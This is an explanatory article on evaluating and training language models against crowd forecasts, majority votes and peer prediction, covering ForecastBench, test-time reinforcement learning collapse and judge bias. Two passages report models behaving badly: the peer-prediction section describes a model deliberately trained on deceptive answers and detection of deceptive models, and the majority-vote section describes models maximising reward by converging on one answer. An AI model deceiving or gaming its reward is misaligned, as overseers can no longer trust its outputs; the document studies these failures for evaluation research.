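The main leaderboard no longer seems to work this way. ForecastBench takes some of its questions, called *market questions*, from forecasting websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reproduced the superforecasters' published score on these questions using only the 57 that had resolved by August 2026. If so, a question such as the Mars landing would not count until its outcome is known.

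The leaderboard now uses the crowd's forecast mainly to measure how hard each question was. On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due, and lower is better. Bastani and colleagues introduced this adjustment in 2025 because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions. In the example, the accurate model's expected adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04, and the copier's is 0. The accurate model now beats the copier by 0.04, the same margin by which it would have lost under the distance rule.

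The leaderboard then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and converts the result to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The average difficulty changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024.

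### Copying the crowd's forecast

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can match a human crowd by looking up the crowd's forecast or remembering it from training. On Manifold, for instance, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model has read those bets, claiming that it forecasts as well as the bettors is circular. Under ForecastBench's original rule, a model that retrieved recent crowd forecasts could get a nearly perfect score on open questions.

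Models on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard don't have to search for the market's forecast, because their prompts include it, usually as it stood ten days before the due date. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasts of the same event should be similar. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, where there is little room to disagree. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying.

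Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The table shows Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026. The figures for ForecastBench's own models are medians over 30 runs. In these runs, the same models answered the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
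| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did barely better than answering 50% every time when the prompt left out the price. Including it raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by copying it, so their changes made the price less accurate on average. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt. A short program with no language model could beat a score of 70 on this scale, which may look like moderate skill.

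Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, got a similar result on 200 resolved market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025. Copying the market price scored 81.5, and the best AI system scored 83.8, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores are higher than those in the table because the questions were different. The same system clearly beat a simple baseline on questions about economic and other data series, where there was no market price to copy.

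The human superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". *Pitfalls* proposes giving every forecaster the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score comes close to this, but it compares forecasters with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would therefore appear slightly worse than the market.

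### Confidence and belief updating

Some evaluators use the crowd's forecast to decide how confident a model should be. FOReCAst, a benchmark that tests models' confidence as well as their predictions, takes its reference confidence levels from Metaculus. The reasoning is that a model should lose marks for being certain about an uncertain event, even if the event happens.

Outcomes can also reveal overconfidence, but only over many questions. Across many events with a true probability of 90%, a model that always forecasts 100% will have an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.09 for one that forecasts 90%. The crowd's forecast can reveal the problem on a single question if the crowd itself is neither too cautious nor too confident.

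*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), a later paper from the FOReCAst team, tested how models react to news. The team paired yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news headlines, 1,613 pairs in all. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the week before, and kept the article most similar to the comment. Each model gave a probability as of the day the question opened and another after seeing the headline. The team compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

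One argument for scoring against the crowd is that the outcome is the wrong standard for judging an update. If good news arrives about a project that later fails, a sensible forecaster should still have raised the probability of success at the time. The change in the crowd's forecast gives an estimate of how large that increase should have been.

The six models in the test were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in 35% of cases. When the researchers asked only which way the headline should move the forecast, if at all, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases. Showing the models all the earlier headlines as well did not help, and neither did showing them the crowd's forecast.

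Some of the mismatch probably comes from the test itself:

- The models answered on a ten-point scale, so their smallest possible change was about 10 percentage points, while any movement by the crowd counted. A model that rightly thought a headline was worth two points had no way to show it.
- The crowd's change covered everything since the question opened, but in the main test the model saw only one headline.
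- The researchers converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 50% into a confidence of 0.5 but 90% into 0.70 and 100% into only 0.73. A model that gave exactly the crowd's 90% would therefore look overconfident.

Even without these problems, a model could lose marks for reacting correctly to news that the crowd had missed or exaggerated.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can also test a model's forecasts against each other, without an outcome or a crowd forecast. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten consistency rules, including that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens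 must equal the probability that both happen.

They measure each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, the profit is

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when the two forecasts, a and b, add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057 because the same error matters more when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

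Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, and one who is sure of a coherent but false account of the future passes all ten.

However, the more consistent models that Paleka and colleagues tested also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little indication of accuracy. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. The correlation may arise simply because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

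The link between consistency and accuracy did not hold when the researchers optimised for consistency. They built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until they fit together. It became more consistent on the checks it had optimised for, but not on the others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. Consistency may therefore be useful for comparing ordinary models but much less useful for comparing models trained to be consistent. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so that others can test whether the link holds over longer periods.

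### Waiting for the outcome

Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids circularity and doesn't penalize a model for beating the crowd, but it takes time. ForecastBench starts resolving a new model's forecasts after 14 days and waits 50 days before ranking it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. By then a developer may have released another model, and results from 50 days are weak evidence of how accurate a model's forecasts for the next decade will be.

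*Backtesting* is faster. The evaluator asks a model about events that took place after its training ended and tries to hide what happened. *Pitfalls*, by Paleka and colleagues, shows how easily the answer can leak. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which somebody could have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can infer that the answer is no. Search engines also leak information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

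Even scoring against real outcomes can favor the wrong forecaster, because many questions may depend on the same event. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well on many political questions if that candidate wins. When many models compete, the top model may be ahead because of a lucky bet like this. Testing over several separate periods helps, but it means waiting even longer for results.

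### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as small teams of excellent human forecasters. Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which it hid the forecasts of ten professional forecasters from the AI systems, so the systems could not copy them. On 99 questions that both teams answered, the combined forecast of the best AI systems scored 1.25 points below that of the professionals. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above, so the two teams may have been equally good. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

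Nine of the ten professionals finished above every individual AI system in the combined ranking. Metaculus's own best entry used GPT-5.1, so newer models may have done better since.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

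Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that it becomes less reliable over time.

Beating the market is harder than matching superforecasters. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human standard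 from the start. But Cassi's system attracted attention because it had scored well on much the same questions, so part of its lead may be luck.

The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 in which superforecasters and current AI systems could answer the same questions at the same time.

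## What does a model learn from training on agreed answers?

A model that is only evaluated against a crowd's answers loses marks where it disagrees, whereas training on those answers changes the model until it agrees.

### Training on labels from people

In supervised training, a developer shows a model many labelled items and adjusts it to give each label a higher probability. A *hard label* is the crowd's chosen answer, treated as certain. A *probability label* keeps some of the crowd's uncertainty, and can be either the share of votes for an answer or the posterior probability that the answer is correct. Suppose seven out of ten workers see a tumour in a scan, and each worker is right 70% of the time. The share of votes for "tumour" is 0.7. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds of a tumour are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which gives a posterior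 probability of 0.97. A model trained on vote shares therefore learns to predict how workers vote, and would need posteriors as labels to learn how likely a tumour is.

The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. This is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often similar items carry each label. Suppose the crowd gets a random 20% of labels wrong. Scans that clearly show a tumour will carry the label "tumour" 80% of the time, and a model trained on enough of them will give "tumour" a probability of 80%. The model is less confident than it should be, but the answer it rates most probable is still correct for these scans.

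Systematic bias doesn't average out. If unclear guidelines lead every worker to label harmless cysts as tumours, the model learns to make the same mistake, and training it on more scans labelled this way only makes it more confident.

A developer who knows the crowd's error rates can correct for them. Suppose the crowd says "tumour" for 90% of scans with a tumour and 30% of those without, and that 40% of the scans with a certain appearance contain one. The label "tumour" then appears on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of those scans, so a model trained on the raw labels would wrongly rate a tumour as more likely than not. To correct this, the developer can convert the model's probability p into the label frequency it implies, 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), before comparing it with the labels. The best fit is then p = (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4, the true share.

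This correction works only if the error rates are the same for every kind of scan. Suppose 30% of the harmless scans show cysts, and the crowd mistakes all of these, but no other harmless scans, for tumours. The overall false-alarm rate is still 30%, but for cysts the formula gives p = (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17. The closest possible probability is 1, so the corrected model still classifies every cyst as a tumour.

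Wrong labels sometimes do little damage in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several solutions to a problem and gets a reward for each one whose final answer matches the label. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the correct answers to a randomly chosen share of the training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well on new problems as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse from 50% onwards, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs, which are rare in Qwen's training text. Because the mislabelled problems were chosen at random, the wrong labels probably didn't favour any one faulty method that the model could have learned.

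### Majority votes as rewards

A model can also supply its own labels. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the test problems themselves without showing it the answers:

1. Sample 64 solutions to a problem from the model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution with that answer and 0 to the others.
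4. Use 32 of the solutions to make rewarded ones more likely, and repeat with the updated model.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that were correct before and after this training. AMC is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
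| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 |

Math scores rose sharply, but the score on GPQA's science questions fell slightly. On MATH-500, the model did nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), against a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. Weak mathematics wouldn't explain why the model did worse on the easiest problems than on medium ones, so before training it may often have failed to finish or to state its answer clearly.

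Zuo and colleagues also ask how training can work when the most common answer is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 11 of the 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and the other 53 give different wrong answers. The shared answer becomes the label, so the 11 solutions are wrongly rewarded, but the other 53 correctly get no reward, and 83% of the rewards are correct.

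That figure overstates how good the rewards are, because the 11 solutions that training makes more likely are all wrong. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would be 100% accurate on this problem, but the model would learn nothing. A wrong label does less harm when the model's errors are scattered across many answers, but it still rewards wrong solutions. On yes-or-no questions, errors can't scatter, so a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

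A better explanation for the gains is that training on one problem helps with others. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than its original majority-vote accuracy. This couldn't have happened if each label had affected only its own problem.

### How the majority's answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the rewards do to a single problem. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the size of this penalty. If the majority's answer currently has probability p, the best response to one round of rewards is to raise it to

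p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Training on agreed answers multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. In practice, one update produces only part of this increase.

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and each round multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5. The table shows the probability of the correct answer when it starts just below or just above one half.

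| Round | Starts at 45% | Starts at 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% |

He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every round of training makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. In the limit, the model always gives the answer it originally gave most often. If training on one problem did not affect answers to others, the model's accuracy would end up equal to that of its original majority vote.

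*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling more solutions doesn't help the correct answer win the vote when the model's usual answer is wrong. A correct answer with a probability of 45% wins a vote of 65 samples about 21% of the time by luck, but a vote of 1,025 samples less than 0.1% of the time.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

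He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on correct answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem continued to agree more with each other, but its accuracy on other problems fell. The researchers varied the training settings, but nearly every version eventually got worse, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

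*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already described models that learned consistency instead of correctness, and suggested stopping training early. But developers can't use agreement to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by answering "0" to every problem, just as people paid for agreeing with each other could all say "no". Rahman and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Its accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as the model converged on a single output. In their experiments, majority-vote rewards helped only models that already had extra training in mathematics.

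Wang and colleagues tried majority-vote training on five models and six tests. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In one collapse, Qwen2.5-1.5B was training on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all its majority answers were wrong, but its agreement with itself approached 100% while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the same model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would give.

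He et al. consider this kind of training safe on small sets of problems, because it changes the model's behaviour less broadly. But the AIME 2025 run collapsed with only 30 problems, so using a small set does not guarantee that training is safe.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual MATH-500 problems through training and looked at those on which Llama-3.2-3B ended up worse or was always wrong. On these problems, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never by the final third. The "extinction window" is the period before correct answers disappear, and models rarely recovered after that.

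The researchers chose these problems because they ended badly, so some decline was inevitable. Even so, a correct answer that usually wins the vote should become more common under the single-problem formula. Training on other problems may have pushed the model away from the correct answer, which would mean transfer between problems can hurt as well as help.

Across three models and two tests, Lin and colleagues classed 44.5% of problems as right from the start, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. The last two figures aren't quite comparable, because a drop in accuracy was enough for a problem to count as degraded, but it counted as learned only if the model couldn't solve it before training and could afterwards. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems while its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the drops must have been small or the gains elsewhere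 large. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems, got worse on only 0.8%. Larger models may also get worse on fewer problems, but neither Lin's team nor Wang's tested any with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Repairing the reward

Lin and colleagues use changes in the majority's answer as a warning sign. While the majority answer to a problem keeps changing from step to step, their method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the votes then settle firmly on one answer, the method skips some updates for that problem. The method raised the average score on four mathematics tests by 2 to 5 percentage points over ordinary majority-vote training, depending on the model.

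*CoRE* (2026) also rewards smaller groups of solutions if they are coherent and confident. Across 42 combinations of model and test, it raised accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority vote. Such methods still learn only from the model's own answers, which give "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

Running code can provide some evidence from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the calculations in each solution into a short program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. Suppose 40 solutions give a wrong answer and fail the check, while 10 give the right answer and pass. If each passing solution counts as five votes, the right answer wins 50 to 40.

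This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with ordinary majority-vote training to 20.8%. Each of five models gained an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points across three mathematics tests, and on MATH-500 the gains were larger on harder problems. The check is good at catching arithmetic slips but less likely to catch a solution that starts from the wrong equation, because the program follows the solution's own steps. He et al. see more promise in rewards from compilers and proof checkers, whose verdicts don't depend on which answer the model favors.

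What a model learns from majority-vote rewards also depends on its earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, Llama-3.2-3B learned nothing useful from these rewards. The same rewards improved it considerably after it had been trained further on mathematical text and worked solutions.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Majority vote works only if answers are short enough to match exactly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score whole written answers, including the reasoning. Their method has three roles:

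- The *source* is the model whose answer receives the score.
- The *target* is another model that answers the same question.
- The *expert* is a separate model, possibly a much weaker one, that predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's.

The participants take turns as source and target. If Aₛ is the source's answer, Aₜ the target's, and Pⱼ the probability according to expert j, the source's score is

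Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ)].

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before seeing the source's answer. If that probability rises to 0.5 afterwards, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it falls to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The prompt includes both models' answers to three earlier questions to show the expert how the two models' answers are related.

The source can score well without agreeing with the target. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes, so a correct answer may help the expert predict a wrong one, but a confused answer helps much less in predicting a correct one.

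### What the guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. They assume that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and that participants do not collude. Participants are honest if they report the answer they privately reached, whether or not it is true.

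If everyone is honest, the expected score for each pairing is the *mutual information* between the source's and the target's answers, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Altering an answer before reporting it can't add information about anyone else's answer, so lying can't raise the expected score. But if everyone swaps "yes" and "no", and the experts know it, no information is lost and the scores stay the same. The flipped solution from reliability estimation is therefore an equilibrium here too.

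A second theorem lets participants and experts start with different beliefs, provided that these beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then nearly optimal if there are enough of both. Two constants, I₀ and L₀, limit how strongly answers can be related and how much beliefs can differ. For |A| possible answers, the numbers of participants and experts must each be at least

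16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work as well, but the theorem says nothing about them.

### A tiny expert and a larger model

The training experiment used four participants, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and one expert, SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. One of the participants had instructions to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on 85 subjects, rewritten from multiple choice to require written answers.

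Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, making the answer with the higher peer-prediction score more likely and the other less likely. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking SmolLM-135M, or even a 7B model, to judge the answers directly.

The experiment shows that a weak model's predictions can help undo training in deception, but not that they can teach a model anything new, because the 8B model already knew the answers before the deceptive training. The same peer-prediction training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model. In addition, three of the four participants were honest, so honest answers were in the majority from the start.

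When used to evaluate models, peer prediction usually ranked Llama's 405B version above the 70B version, and the 70B version above the 8B version. The correlation between a model's average score on a subject and its accuracy was 0.50 overall. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher.

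Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even with experts less than a hundredth of the participants' size. The researchers report that peer prediction resisted deception better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. They suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and gains little from the source, whereas a weak expert has to rely on the source.

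The pattern isn't uniform, though. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions. One of the best results came from a 7B expert assessing 1.5B participants, which is the opposite of the pattern.

### Errors that all participants share

The guarantee rewards models for reporting what they believe, so it can't correct a belief they all share. In the earlier example of scans with a misleading shadow, ordinary workers agree with each other on 82% of scans, but with the more accurate specialist on only 69%.

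Suppose the participants are three ordinary workers and one specialist, both answers are equally common, and the expert knows how often each pair agrees. The mutual information is then 0.22 between two ordinary workers' answers and 0.08 between an ordinary worker's and the specialist's. Each participant's expected score is the sum over the other three participants, which is 0.52 for an ordinary worker and only 0.23 for the specialist. Training on these scores would favour the ordinary workers' less accurate answers.

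The specialist could also raise their expected score from 0.23 to 0.54 by reporting the shadow, as accurately as the others do, instead of the truth. The score would rise to 0.67 once the expert had noticed the change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. The specialist knows both what the scan contains and what the others will probably say, and gets a higher score for reporting the second.

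Written answers partly solve this problem. A specialist who explains that there is a shadow but no tumour tells the expert both facts, and a capable expert could use them to predict the others' mistake.

In the experiments, the mix of honest and deceptive participants sometimes affected which answers scored better. With a 7B expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360M expert, honest answers generally still scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive models from different developers, weak experts could still distinguish the honest models from the deceptive ones.

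These tests cover lies more than shared mistakes. A model instructed to deceive may still have learned the right answer and avoid giving it, so an honest answer can help predict the lie. If every model has learned the same falsehood, none of them supplies the right answer.

The choice of expert also affects whether correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert, −0.04 with a 3B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best.

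## How many verified answers does it take to check a crowd?

An evaluator can measure a crowd's accuracy by verifying a random sample of items and counting how many of the crowd labels are right. If the crowd is right on a share p of all items, about 95% of samples of n items will give a result within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. For a margin of m, the evaluator therefore needs 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² verified items. At 80% accuracy and a margin of five percentage points, that comes to 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246. The table gives the number of verified items for other cases.

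| Crowd's accuracy | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |

The size of the dataset barely affects how many verified answers are needed unless the dataset is small. A sample of 246 is about as informative for 14 million labels as for 100,000, but 198 would be enough for a dataset of 1,000.

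A pass-or-fail check takes fewer verified answers. If the crowd makes no errors on 59 random items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, because a crowd with an error rate of 5% or more would pass less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). An evaluator can learn little from very few items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics on fewer than 15 verified items. At 80% accuracy, a sample of 15 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

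An overall figure can also hide a weakness on one kind of item. If that kind makes up a tenth of the dataset, a sample of 246 will contain about 25 such items, and the margin of error for them alone will be about 16 points.

### Why the sample must be random

Verifying only the items that are easiest to check can bias the estimate of a crowd's accuracy. Suppose these items make up 60% of a dataset, and the crowd is right on 90% of them but on only 65% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 80%, but an evaluator who verifies 246 easy items will probably report close to 90%, with a margin of error of less than four points. Verifying more easy items would shrink the margin without correcting the estimate.

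If nobody can verify the hard items, the evaluator can only calculate a range for the crowd's overall accuracy, from 54% if the crowd is wrong on all of them to 94% if it is right on all of them.

Forecasts have another problem, because a question like the one about Mars can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 such events a probability of 20%, and 20 of them eventually happen. The crowd's average Brier score will be 0.16. But if five happen in the first year, only those five questions will have resolved by then, and the crowd's score on them will be 0.64. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring each batch of questions only after its deadline.

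Verifying only the items on which workers disagree is also misleading, because it skips any item that every worker got wrong in the same way. A random sample includes unanimous items, so it can reveal shared errors that independence tests miss.

The items don't all need the same chance of selection. If hard items cost more to verify, the evaluator could check one in 200 hard items and one in 100 easy ones, then count each checked hard item twice. This works as long as every item has a nonzero chance of selection and the evaluator knows what it is.

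### Correcting a large evaluation with a small sample

A random sample of verified answers can also correct an evaluation that relied on crowd labels. Suppose a model scores 82% against crowd labels on 10,000 items. The evaluator then verifies the answers to another 200 random items from the same source. On these, the model scores 81% against the crowd labels but 74% against the verified answers. The crowd labels overstate the model's accuracy by 7 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%.

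This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let c be 1 if the crowd label marks the model's answer to an item as right and 0 if not, and let s be the same score based on the truth. With N unverified items and n verified ones, the estimate is

(average of c over the N items) + (average of s − c over the n items),

and its variance is

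Var(c)/N + Var(s − c)/n.

When N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so adding more crowd labels soon stops helping.

Suppose the crowd labels in the sample of 200 wrongly accept 10% of the model's answers and wrongly reject 3%. Then Var(s − c) is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125, and the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of 5.0 points. The 200 verified items alone would give an estimate of 74% with a margin of 6.1 points. Without the crowd labels, the evaluator would need about 300 verified items to get a 5.0-point margin.

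The correction can also make the estimate worse. If the crowd labels mis-scored 30% of the model's answers, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, the margin would be 7.6 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the crowd. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with a weight λ. The estimate in the example becomes

74% + λ × (82% − 81%).

The part in brackets is the crowd's estimate of how much harder the verified items were than the rest. λ should be larger when the crowd labels predict the true scores better, and zero when they don't predict them at all. Here the best value is about 0.70, which gives an estimate of 74.7% with a margin of 4.7 points.

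*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its correction on two error rates instead. In the example, the crowd accepts 96% of the model's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. A model with accuracy θ should get a crowd score of 0.96θ + 0.38(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.82 gives an accuracy of 76%. The paper's confidence intervals account for uncertainty from both the test items and the verified items.

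### High agreement is not enough

Researchers often check that an AI judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run their statistics on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo found in simulations that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

A small bias can cause a false positive. Suppose a judge scores long essays 0.2 points too high, and researchers use it to compare two writing tools, one of which produces longer essays. With 500 essays per tool and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the bias alone creates a difference of about three standard errors. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combine several judges, set aside data for validation and have two people score a random subset, but still get a highly significant false positive.

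*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge who scores 85% of a model's answers correctly can still overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. The bias can also differ between models, so an evaluator can't measure it on one model and apply it to another.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two better models are right on all of those and on some others. The model that is right on 85% agrees with the judge on 95%, because both give the same wrong answer on the remaining 15%. The model that is right on 90% agrees with the judge on 90%. Scoring by agreement therefore ranks the worse model higher. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the resulting ranking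 differed greatly from the true one.

On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can use the same verified items for every model. If models write their own answers, the evaluator has to verify a sample from each model.

### How much verification can a crowd save?

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning a study. If crowd labels are plentiful, they reduce the number of verified items needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the crowd labels and the truth.

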